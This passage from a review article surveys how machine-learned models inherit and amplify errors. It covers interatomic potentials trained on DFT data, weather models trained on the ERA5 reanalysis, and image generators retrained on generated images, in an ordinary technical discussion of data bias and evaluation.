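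Multiplying a model's predicted energies by a positive constant can't correct errors in the sign of their curvature. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026) examined curvature in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*. It is positive if the energy rises on both sides of a point, as in a valley, and negative if it falls on both sides, as on a hilltop. Scaling the energy makes a valley deeper or shallower but can't turn a hilltop into a valley.

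One test compared MACE, CHGNet and a newer M3GNet on small crystals, in the directions where the models' energy landscapes were softest. When two of the three models predicted a valley (stable in that direction) and the third disagreed, density functional theory (DFT) calculations matched the majority in 55 of 57 cases. When two predicted a hilltop (unstable), DFT matched them in only 5 of 56. These rates apply only to directions chosen for their softness, but they show that agreement between models is poor evidence that a crystal is unstable.

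A model that predicts a false energy barrier can also predict false stable structures on either side of it. For LiGe₂S, MACE predicted two stable structures separated by a barrier, but DFT relaxed both into the same structure. Liu, Wang and Shen checked ten such predictions, and DFT merged the two structures in nine of them. A search for new materials that relied on MACE would have reported structures that DFT doesn't support.

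### Fine-tuning on the biased model's own simulations

Running simulations with DFT takes a lot of computation, so developers often run them with the universal potential and use DFT only to label selected snapshots. The labels are then as accurate as DFT allows, but the arrangements of atoms come from a biased model.

Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, tested the consequences on a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium. They started from a version of MACE trained only on solid crystals. One approach took all its fine-tuning snapshots from simulations with this universal potential. The other fine-tuned the model after each simulation and used the improved version to run the next one. The table gives the energy error on 22 separate structures, in thousandths of an eV per atom.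 Before fine-tuning, the universal potential's error was 21.2.

| Snapshots used | All from the universal potential | From successively improved models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

Adding more snapshots from the universal potential didn't help. In its simulations, oxygen-hydrogen bond lengths varied too much, as they would in a model with soft bonds, so the new data kept repeating the same unrealistic arrangements. After one round of fine-tuning, the bond lengths varied less, and the next simulation produced arrangements that the universal potential never had.

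Wong and Yang then ran both final models for nine nanoseconds of simulated time. With the model tuned only on the universal potential's snapshots, hydrogen atoms broke away from oxygen and bonded to chlorine, a reaction that shouldn't happen in this liquid. The other model produced no such reactions. The two models had almost identical force errors on the separate test structures, so a developer who checked only those errors would have missed the problem.

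The study included one long run with each model. The better model still underestimated the forces on chlorine atoms in a cluster missing from its tuning data. Repeated fine-tuning also did better in a second test, on a water-based liquid. Together with Deng and colleagues' result, these findings suggest that a few well-chosen structures can improve a model more than many structures from its own simulations.

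### Training on atoms far from rest

A more thorough remedy is to change the original training data. Researchers at Meta built OMat24, a set of 118 million labelled structures, for this purpose (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2026: *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*). They took relaxed crystals and disturbed them by shifting the atoms at random, simulating the crystals at up to 3,000 kelvin, or shaking them and recording how they relaxed again. OMat24 covers a much wider range of forces than MPtrj.

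Models trained only on OMat24 had less softening in energies, forces and vibrations across all the designs tested. Many developers fine-tune such models on MPtrj and similar relaxation data, because the field's main leaderboard, Matbench Discovery, uses the Materials Project's DFT settings, which differ slightly from OMat24's. This fine-tuning brought some of the softening back. The eSEN model had no softening in its vibrations after training on OMat24 alone, but after fine-tuning it had more softening than a version trained on MPtrj from the start.

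This is much better evidence about the cause than the original benchmarks, because the design stayed the same while the data changed. OMat24 is over 60 times as large as MPtrj, so the first improvement could have come from the amount of data instead of its variety. But the fine-tuned models were softer than the ones trained on OMat24 alone, even though they had seen more data in total, which makes that explanation less likely.

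A small dataset can help too. MatPES has about 433,000 structures, fewer than a third as many as MPtrj, but they come from simulations of moving atoms. In *MatCalc*, Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared potentials trained on all three datasets. The table gives average errors against DFT for three of these potentials, except for the two conductivities, where it gives the typical factor by which a prediction was off.

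| Property | MACE, MPtrj | MACE, OMat24 | TensorNet, MatPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shear (GPa) | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Surface energy (J/m²) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Energy of boundaries between crystal grains (J/m²) | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Thermal conductivity | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Ionic conductivity | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Barrier to a moving lithium ion (eV) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The MPtrj model usually erred in the direction expected from softening. For all six pure elements tested, it underestimated the energy needed to remove an atom, by about 1.4 eV in silicon and 1.5 eV in germanium. It also overestimated ionic conductivity in 78% of simulations. TensorNet differs from MACE in design as well as data, so its results are weaker evidence about the cause.

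The lithium barriers are an exception, since better data didn't reduce their average error. That average leaves out calculations that failed to converge on a path, which tended to be the harder ones. Each model had between 91 and 144 of these failures out of 1,681 calculations.

### How much softening remains

Current universal potentials do much better on properties that depend on the shape of the energy landscape. Thermal conductivity is a demanding test because it depends on the landscape's curvature and on how that curvature changes. *ILMlip* (2026) reports a thermal conductivity error of 0.08 (0 is perfect) for the leading model on Matbench Discovery, compared with 0.41 for MACE-MPA-0, a widely used model trained on relaxation data.

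Softening hasn't disappeared, though. Tuzhykov, Soloviev and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential*, tested a recent version of SevenNet-Omni, a model family trained on 250 million structures from 15 datasets. They removed one or two carbon atoms from coronene, a flat molecule of 24 carbon and 12 hydrogen atoms. The model underestimated the energy needed to remove them in all 28 cases. The average shortfall grew with the number of carbon–hydrogen bonds broken at the molecule's edge, from 0.30 to 0.74 eV for one missing atom and from 0.65 to 1.11 eV for two. When the researchers rotated a bond without removing any atoms, the model's average energy was within 0.013 eV of the DFT value.

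One molecule is too little evidence to tell how common this is, but the error fits the sampling explanation because it is large where atoms have lost neighbours and almost absent elsewhere. SevenNet-Omni also avoided all three false instabilities that Liu, Wang and Shen tested it on, so a model can improve substantially on one kind of structure and still underestimate the forces in another.

### Errors inherited from the labels

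All of these comparisons treat DFT as the correct answer. DFT has errors of its own, which a potential learns from its labels, much as a weather model can learn the errors of the physical model behind its training data. A potential's total error has two parts:

model − experiment = (model − DFT) + (DFT − experiment)

Better sampling can shrink the first part. It can't shrink the second, which would remain even if the model copied DFT perfectly.

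The two errors can look alike. Most of these datasets use a version of DFT called PBE, which makes solids slightly too large and too easy to compress, so even a potential that learned PBE perfectly would seem too soft compared with experiments. To separate the errors, Liu, Thakur and colleagues compared three pairs of potentials. The potentials in each pair had the same design, but one had learned from PBE and the other from r²SCAN, a version of DFT that describes solids more accurately. Switching to r²SCAN changed TensorNet's typical error in thermal conductivity from −30% to −2%. For another model, QET, it changed the typical error in thermal expansion from +24% to +2%. Since the labels were the main difference within each pair, this is strong evidence that the PBE models inherited most of those errors from PBE.

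A model and the DFT calculations it is compared with can also err in the same direction. Tuzhykov and colleagues cite more exact calculations in which standard DFT underestimated the energy needed to remove an atom from graphene by about 1 eV on average. If coronene is similar, SevenNet-Omni's estimates are even further below the true values than the comparison with DFT suggests.

Labels can also be inconsistent with one another. The Materials Project applies a correction, Hubbard U, to the energies of eight metals, including iron and nickel, but only when the simulated cell also contains oxygen or fluorine. *Better without U* (Warford, Thiemann and Csányi, 2026) gives the example of a chromium slab and a distant oxygen molecule. Without the correction, their combined energy is −683 eV, almost exactly the sum of their separate energies (−673 and −9.9 eV). The correction raises the combined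 energy, even though the molecule is too far away to affect the metal.

A model trained on such labels learns that energy rises when oxygen comes near one of these metals, and so predicts that the metal repels it. MACE trained on OMat24 predicted that oxygen wouldn't bind to any of the eight, although iron does bind oxygen when it rusts. Liu, Thakur and colleagues tested four potentials trained on labels of this kind. For oxygen and three oxygen-containing molecules on the eight metals, the average errors were between 3.1 and 5.8 eV, compared with at most 0.43 eV for other combinations of metal and molecule.

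Warford and colleagues found that this problem was worst in models trained on OMat24, the dataset that did most to reduce softening, even though MPtrj applies the same correction. Many of OMat24's corrected structures contain little oxygen, so the nearest oxygen atom is often at the edge of the range the model takes into account. The model then learns that the energy jumps as soon as oxygen comes within that range.

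Adding more structures with the same labels wouldn't solve this, and Warford and colleagues suspect it could make matters worse. They recommend leaving the correction out of future datasets, as MatPES does. For existing data, they subtracted a fixed amount of energy for each corrected metal atom, which reduced the errors but didn't remove them. Fine-tuning the OMat24 model on MatPES worked best, and the resulting model predicted oxygen binding on these metals more accurately than any other they tested.

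## Weather models trained on reconstructed past weather

Most AI weather models are trained on a reconstruction of past weather made partly with a physical model. They can inherit that model's errors, much as materials models inherit errors from density functional theory (DFT).

### How ERA5 combines measurements with a forecast

Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere only at certain places and times. A reanalysis fills in the rest by running a modern forecasting model over the past and repeatedly correcting it with the measurements. Developers usually train AI weather models on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives hourly estimates for the whole globe from 1940 to the present, on a grid of about 31 km.

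Each correction weighs a short forecast against a new measurement. For a single temperature, a simplified version is

estimate = forecast + *K* × (measurement − forecast)

where *K* is between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the measurement. Suppose the physical model always runs 2°C too cold in some valley. With a good station there and a *K* of 0.8, the estimate is only 0.4°C too cold. With no measurements nearby, *K* is effectively 0 and the whole error remains.

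Measurements correct some quantities in reconstructed weather more than others. ERA5 takes in temperature and pressure readings directly, but its physical model generates the rainfall figures (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*).

An AI model typically learns to take ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at one time and predict the estimate for a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. Training brings the model's predictions closer to ERA5, but it can't remove ERA5's errors.

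### Checking forecasts against weather stations

Most tests of AI weather models use ERA5 as the correct answer, which hides any error the model inherited from it. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, instead compared seven models with measurements from India, mainly during the South Asian monsoon. The models included NVIDIA's FourCastNet, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS. Their average errors in temperature and wind were 15% to 45% larger when measured against 458 weather stations than against ERA5. Some of that difference probably comes from comparing a single point with a grid square about 25 km wide, rather than from errors in ERA5.

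The models tended to match the data they had trained on. Most were closest to ERA5, but Aurora, which had trained on a mixture of datasets, was closest to forecasts from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. GraphCast's forecasts were closest to ERA5 up to a day ahead and to HRES after that, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES data.

The choice of reference can also change which model looks best. On a map of temperature errors against ERA5 for one July day, Aurora did worse than GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast. Against the stations, over all of 2022, Aurora and AIFS predicted temperature best, and FourCastNet, which also did poorly on the map, was one of the two best models for east-west wind. The map is a weak basis for ranking the models because it covers only one day.

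*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that rankings depend on the reference. The study used both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. The operational analysis has a finer grid and comes from a newer version of the physical model. The two datasets often differ on extremes. In 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 local heat records and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

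A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 predicted record heat better than ECMWF's physical ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) when scored against ERA5, but worse when scored against the operational analysis. Models fine-tuned on the operational analysis clearly beat the ensemble against that analysis, but had mixed results against ERA5. Much of their advantage in mountains disappeared when they were scored against ERA5, because they had learned fine temperature detail that ERA5 smooths out. They also beat the ensemble against 5,778 weather stations, so their advantage didn't come only from the choice of reference.

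Rainfall in India is another likely case of inherited bias. Gupta and colleagues found that GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast predicted too much light rain and too little heavy rain compared with rain gauges. Their mix of light and heavy rain closely matched ERA5's. ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India, so the bias probably comes from the physical model behind it. GraphCast also tended to predict less rain than ERA5, so not all of its error was inherited.

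### Places with few measurements

Mozaffari and colleagues argue that AI could widen the gap in forecast quality between rich and poor countries. They cite studies that found errors in ERA5's air temperatures in the Ethiopian highlands and showed that ERA5 agrees less well with measurements in much of the tropics, but they didn't run a new test. In the Amazon, ERA5 misses some effects of deforestation because its land-use maps never change.

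One study found that temperature forecasts for seven days ahead in high-income countries were more accurate than forecasts for one day ahead in low-income countries. Sparse measurements may not explain all of this gap, since many low-income countries are in the tropics and have different weather. Another study compared AIFS with HRES and found that AIFS improved forecasts most in wealthier and more densely populated regions. AIFS therefore widened an existing gap, but this doesn't show that it exaggerated a skew in its training data.

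Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that training to reduce average error favours well-measured regions because those regions supply more data. That is doubtful for models trained on ERA5, which has a value for every grid square. A region with few stations still supplies a full set of training examples, though less accurate ones.

### Forecasts that lag behind a warming climate

ERA5 can also bias a model's predictions where its values are accurate, because most of them describe a cooler climate than today's. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) tested two weather models, FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and ACE2, a climate model that can simulate many decades. They compared predicted land temperatures from December to February with ERA5, excluding Antarctica and Greenland.

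| Model | Average training year | Period predicted | Average error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, 2 days ahead | 1997 | 2020–2025 | −0.35 |
| FourCastNet, 9 days ahead | 1997 | 2020–2025 | −0.45 |
| Pangu-Weather, 2 days ahead | 1998 | 2020–2025 | −0.26 |
| Pangu-Weather, 9 days ahead | 1998 | 2020–2025 | −0.07 |
| ACE2 | about 1975 | 1996–2010 | −0.35 |

Overall, the predictions most resembled temperatures from 15 to 20 years earlier. In the eastern United States, the lag was 20 to 25 years for the weather models and about 30 for ACE2. ACE2's predictions were coldest over North America, Europe and Russia, where winters have warmed fastest.

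Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models are pulled towards the average climate of their training data, which is centred 25 to 30 years before the periods they predicted. They didn't test this by retraining a model on more recent years, but they cite earlier work that fits this explanation. In that work, AI weather models were generally too warm in the climate of 1955, slightly too cold in that of 2023 and much too cold in a projected climate for 2049.

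The weather models' errors could also come from a mismatch between datasets. Their forecasts started from the US Global Forecast System's analysis, but the researchers measured the errors against ERA5, so any difference between the two would count as bias. A bias towards an older climate should also grow as a forecast runs on, yet Pangu-Weather's error shrank. The result for ACE2 is less ambiguous because its simulation started from ERA5 in 1940 and ran for decades.

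ACE2 also received the carbon dioxide level for each date, which could have indicated how warm the climate should be, but its predictions were still too cold. The study doesn't establish why, but the levels were within the range of ACE2's training data, which included years both before and after 1996–2010.

One possible reason is that carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model can use it to tell the date. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) warn in *AIMIP Phase 1* that a model could then memorise when events such as major El Niños happened. The model would be learning a spurious correlation, not how carbon dioxide affects temperature. But ACE2.1, a later version trained without carbon dioxide, reproduced the warming trend less accurately, probably because of the omission.

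### How squared-error training smooths the weather

A model can distort the weather even if its training data is perfect. Many AI models that give a single forecast are trained to minimise mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between forecast and outcome. For a given set of starting conditions,

mean squared error = (forecast − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes

Only the first term depends on the model's forecast, so the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 100 km/h to the town it hits and 20 km/h to the other. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 60 km/h for both towns, although neither will have that wind.

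Small features suffer most because they become unpredictable soonest. For the best possible forecast,

variance of the forecasts = variance of the weather − variance that can't be predicted

If 90% of the variance in small features is unpredictable a few days ahead, the forecasts will contain only 10% of it.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, found this loss of fine detail in every model they tested that had trained on squared error. They also cite an experiment that isolated the effect of the loss function by changing it while keeping GraphCast's network and data the same. The smallest features GraphCast could represent realistically shrank from 1,250 km across to 160 km. Gupta and colleagues found that GenCast, which samples possible weather instead of averaging it, matched ERA5's fine detail in wind almost exactly, while most of the other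 models had too little.

Averaging makes unusual weather rarer in the forecasts than in the data, and sampling avoids this. The mechanism is similar to the one in the cooking example, where always giving the most likely answer removed the minority from the output.

Smoothing lowers some forecasts and raises others, so it doesn't explain an overall cold bias, but it may explain another of Landsberg and Barnes's results. The hottest tenth of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts was 0.91°C too cold on average, while the coldest tenth had almost no error. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the training data contained too little modern heat. But smoothing also makes hot extremes too cold, and it makes cold extremes too warm. If it moved each by about 0.45°C, adding the model's average error of −0.45°C would produce the same pattern.

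### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on local records set in 2020. A value counted as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 for the same grid square and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

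GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES did better than all three AI models on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

Wessel and colleagues call the comparison unfair. HRES simulates one way the weather could develop, so it can produce extremes, while these AI models estimate the average outcome. When records were broken, HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's own physical ensemble more than 80% of the time. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the ensemble average would also look bad at predicting records, even though it comes from a physical model.

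Averaging can even produce errors that grow with the size of the record. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the best possible forecast captures a share *r*² of their variance, then on days that turn out *d* degrees above normal

average shortfall = (1 − *r*²) × *d*

With *r*² = 0.9, forecasts will average 9 degrees above normal for days that turn out 10 above, and 18 for days that turn out 20 above. This underprediction would happen even if the training data contained plenty of hotter days, so it isn't evidence that the model fails to extrapolate.

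Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on events chosen because the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. The formula doesn't apply to events chosen this way, so averaging may not explain the whole result. The AI models may also have had trouble extrapolating.

To make a fairer comparison, Wessel and colleagues tested the operational version of GenCast and FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on record heat in 2022. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability it gave to a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). For forecasts three days ahead, FGN's score was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's 21% better. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for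 FGN.

FGN's advantage in forecasts three days ahead shrank to 10% when they were checked against station measurements. The study also covers only one year and one variable. Still, it is strong evidence that AI models aren't generally worse than physical models at predicting record heat, and that the type of forecast matters a great deal.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

A local record may still resemble weather from other places in a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case by removing strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. They dropped every example in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other versions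 on the full data and on data with the same number of examples removed at random but the strong storms kept.

The test used 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. The versions trained on strong storms predicted them fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In the version trained without any, predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with an already strong storm, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast ordinary weather as well as the other versions did.

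Because the researchers changed only the training data, the missing storms must have caused the failure, at least in FourCastNet. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure remained in the training data but didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When the researchers removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the resulting model still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to Category 5.

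A storm's path is easier to predict than its strength because the path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in the training data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared FGN and GenCast with ECMWF's physical ensemble on cyclones from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble to the storm's actual position for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast did so for 78%. Some models may predict rare paths less well. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly.

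The winds in FGN's and GenCast's storms were weaker than those in ECMWF's operational analysis, and ERA5's were weaker still. Developers had pretrained both models on ERA5 and fine-tuned them on the operational analysis, but the models' storms stayed closer in strength to ERA5's. This fits Salman and colleagues' finding that a bias from pretraining can survive fine-tuning, although Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance doesn't prove pretraining is the cause.

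The choice of storms may account for some of the shortfall. The study included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so even a perfect ensemble would contain some forecasts in which the storm stayed weak. But the physical ensemble forecast the same storms and came closer to the winds in the operational analysis.

### Simulating decades of climate

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tests whether AI models can simulate the climate over decades. In its first phase, Henn and colleagues compared eight AI models with GFDL-CM4, a conventional physical model. The AI models were meant to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. They then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, using observed sea surface temperatures.

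Most of the AI models were closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4 was, and they generally reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better. The AI models had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4's developers had not tuned their model to match it.

Most of the AI models were too cold in 2015–2024, the years after their training data ended. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and two versions of ArchesWeather captured the recent warming fairly well, but ACE2.1 and two others did not. DLESyM had an advantage because its training data included the first year and a half of the test period. The other models had similar training data, so an older training climate doesn't inevitably make a model too cold, and the model's design also matters.

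The models disagreed much more when the researchers raised the sea temperature by 2°C or 4°C. NeuralGCM and DLESyM predicted extra warming over land, as physical models do. ACE2.1 and two others predicted that parts of the land would cool, which isn't plausible. A model can therefore reproduce the recent climate well and still be unreliable for a much warmer one.

### Attempts to correct the models

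KIT (2026), the university where Zhang works, lists adding simulated extreme events to the training data as a possible solution. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show one way to make them. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but they found small changes to its starting conditions that made a weather model turn it west like Hurricane Sandy. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms could fill gaps in the record, but they may also contain the errors of the model that produced them.

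Developers can also combine AI with physical equations, as in NeuralGCM. Its plausible response to warmer seas is encouraging. But DLESyM, which doesn't use them, also responded plausibly, so the AIMIP results don't show that physical equations are necessary.

Models trained on ERA5 can also lose accuracy when they are used for real forecasts. Even the preliminary version of ERA5 appears about five days late, so these forecasts have to start from a different analysis. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct the starting conditions without retraining the model. The method repeatedly adjusts the conditions until the model's short forecast agrees better with real measurements.

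The method made forecasts more accurate for all five AI models tested, especially in the first few days. However, the main tests used measurements from up to six hours after the forecast's start time, which wouldn't be available for a forecast issued immediately. The researchers also judged accuracy against ERA5, so their results don't show whether the method corrects errors the models inherited from ERA5.

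The most direct remedy is to train on the measurements themselves. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations have begun to appear. Mozaffari and colleagues expect developers to keep relying on reanalysis until such models perform as well as existing ones. Training on measurements would avoid the errors that a physical model adds to ERA5, but places with few instruments would still supply little data.

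## Image models trained on generated images

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, which now contains generated images as well as photographs. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found images from several older generators in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. One model's output can therefore become the next model's training data. If the first model amplified a skew, the second inherits the larger skew and may amplify it again. Similarly, a materials model fine-tuned only on its own simulations kept repeating the same unrealistic arrangements of atoms.

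### Three generations of pictures

Suppose 30% of the people in a set of engineer photographs are women. A generator learns from the set and draws 1,000 new pictures. A second generator learns only from those pictures and draws 1,000 more, and a third learns from the second's pictures. The table uses invented numbers to compare women's share under two ways of drawing the pictures.

| | In proportion to the data | Preferring typical pictures |
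|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 30% | 30% |
| First generator | 31% | 15.5% |
| Second generator | 29% | 3.3% |
| Third generator | 30% | 0.1% |

In the first column, each generator copies the shares it learned, apart from random changes of typically about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. In the second column, each generator squares the odds, which pushes the share steadily in one direction. For example, odds of 30 to 70 become 9 to 49, so women's share of the pictures falls from 30% to 15.5%, and the next generator starts from there.

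Real generators often prefer typical pictures. Strong guidance has this effect, and so do people who publish only the most convincing results.

Drawing in proportion isn't completely safe either, because each generator learns its predecessor's chance errors. The share of women therefore drifts at random, and without new photographs it must eventually reach 0% or 100%. In this example, women would disappear 70% of the time and men 30% of the time. The drift would be slow, taking about 700 generations to halve the chance that two random pictures show people of different genders.

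### When feedback stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much real data can limit this process. They studied models that label images rather than draw them. In each round, people label *m* new images and the current model labels *k*. Developers add all of them to the dataset and train the next model from scratch. If δ is the most that any newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data, then

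total amplification ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

This assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset. If each model adds at most one percentage point and people label half of the new images, total amplification won't exceed two points, however many rounds there are. The limit rises to five points if people label only a fifth of the new images, and there is no limit if they label none.

A model that samples its answers in proportion to the data has a small δ, while one that always gives the most likely answer can have a large one, as in the cooking example. Taori and Hashimoto tested both situations with image classifiers. In the first test, half of the images showed dogs, and the classifier's mistakes roughly followed the proportions in the data. After 90 rounds in which it labelled 80% of the new images, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points.

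The second test used activities from imSitu in which women made up about 70% of the people. The first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images and 95% when it labelled half. Predictions for activities skewed towards men shifted further towards men. Most of the amplification therefore came from the first model, before any feedback, partly because 90% left little room for an increase. With a δ of about 20 points, the formula allows amplification beyond 100% in both cases, so it sets no useful limit here.

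### Losing rare cases

Repeated training on generated data can also remove rare cases, which researchers call model collapse. If one picture in 1,000 shows a rare kind of person, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the next generator has no example to learn from, and the group can't return unless developers add real data.

Alemohammad and colleagues demonstrated the loss by training chains of generators on faces and handwritten digits. When the generators sampled without favoring typical images, quality and variety both declined within five generations. Favoring typical images preserved quality but reduced variety faster. By the tenth generation, the digits were still realistic, but all images of the same digit looked nearly identical. Keeping the original photographs in the training data only slowed the decline, while adding enough new photographs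 in each generation prevented it.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained each image generator on its predecessor's images and each classifier on the previous classifier's labels to see how this affected social groups. On CelebA, where the groups were men and women, the smaller group fell to 0% of the generated images within ten generations.

This dramatic result is weak evidence about current generators, because even the first CelebA generator represented the data badly, and the classifiers trained on its images did little better than chance. The direction of collapse was also hard to predict. A chain trained on coloured digits ended up drawing something like an 8 without much change in the balance of colours, and a chain trained on FairFace lost image quality but kept its balance of groups. Wyllie and colleagues describe their design as a worst case,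 because every generated image came from the immediately preceding model. When they made half of the training data real, the decline was much slower.

They also tried choosing each training batch so that every combination of group and label was about equally common. This generally made the classifiers fairer, but on FairFace the generator produced too few images of people from the smallest racial groups to balance the batches. Reusing the few available images can also repeat their errors more often.

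A developer could easily miss all of this. When Wyllie and colleagues tested their classifiers against labels from the previous classifier, accuracy was almost 100% and the groups appeared to have equal error rates. The decline was visible only when they tested on real images with their original labels.

### Replacing photographs in COCO and CC3M

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested one round of training on generated images. They used captions from COCO and CC3M, a collection of web images with alt text, to generate images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used model. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the original images with generated ones and trained new models on each version.

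The models trained on CC3M were versions of OpenCLIP. As the share of generated images grew, the gap in how well the models matched captions to pictures widened between age groups, shrank between men and women, and stayed about the same between people with lighter and darker skin. About half of the tests showed no clear trend.

Chen and colleagues trained two captioning models, ClipCap and a standard Transformer, on COCO. They removed caption words that directly revealed gender or skin tone, then measured how well a classifier could still guess each attribute. The table gives the score for the model's captions minus the score for human captions, so a higher number means the model added more bias.

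| Generated images | ClipCap, gender | Transformer, gender | ClipCap, skin tone | Transformer, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| All | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Gender bias had no consistent trend in either model. The Transformer's skin-tone bias score ended at the level where it started, but ClipCap's nearly tripled. More than half of that increase came when the last real photographs were removed, which also made the captions much worse overall.

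Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. First, the original collections were heavily skewed, so replacing their photographs changes little if the generator has a similar skew. COCO's validation images, for example, include 9,873 labelled as showing people with lighter skin and 1,096 with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to blur faces in pictures of several people, which could make gender and age harder to learn. The researchers didn't test either explanation separately.

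The prompts probably matter too. Seshadri and colleagues found little amplification when they used training captions as prompts, so Chen and colleagues' method probably produces images in roughly the same proportions as the data. People who simply ask for "an engineer" may add pictures to the web that are more skewed than those in this experiment. The experiment also covered only one generation, and CLIP's original training set has about 130 times as many images as CC3M.

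No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a generator from 2025 or 2026. The result could well differ, because newer generators draw clearer faces, and a reduction in bias that depended on blur would disappear. Newer generators also have skews that they could pass on. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found such skews in later versions of Stable Diffusion.

The closest related studies are only partly comparable. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) repeatedly added generated images to classifiers' training data and also found that the change in bias depended on the dataset, the classifier and the quality of the generator. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found a more consistent increase in bias when they repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had generated. In one version of the experiment,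 a social bias score rose from 0.51 to 0.65 after one round, while general knowledge barely changed. After five rounds, the bias score had reached 1.02 and general knowledge had fallen. This suggests that checking only a model's overall quality could miss an early rise in bias, but it doesn't show that image models behave the same way.

### People as part of the loop

Generated images can also affect later training data by influencing the people who take, caption and select pictures. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the first step, whether generated images change people's judgements.

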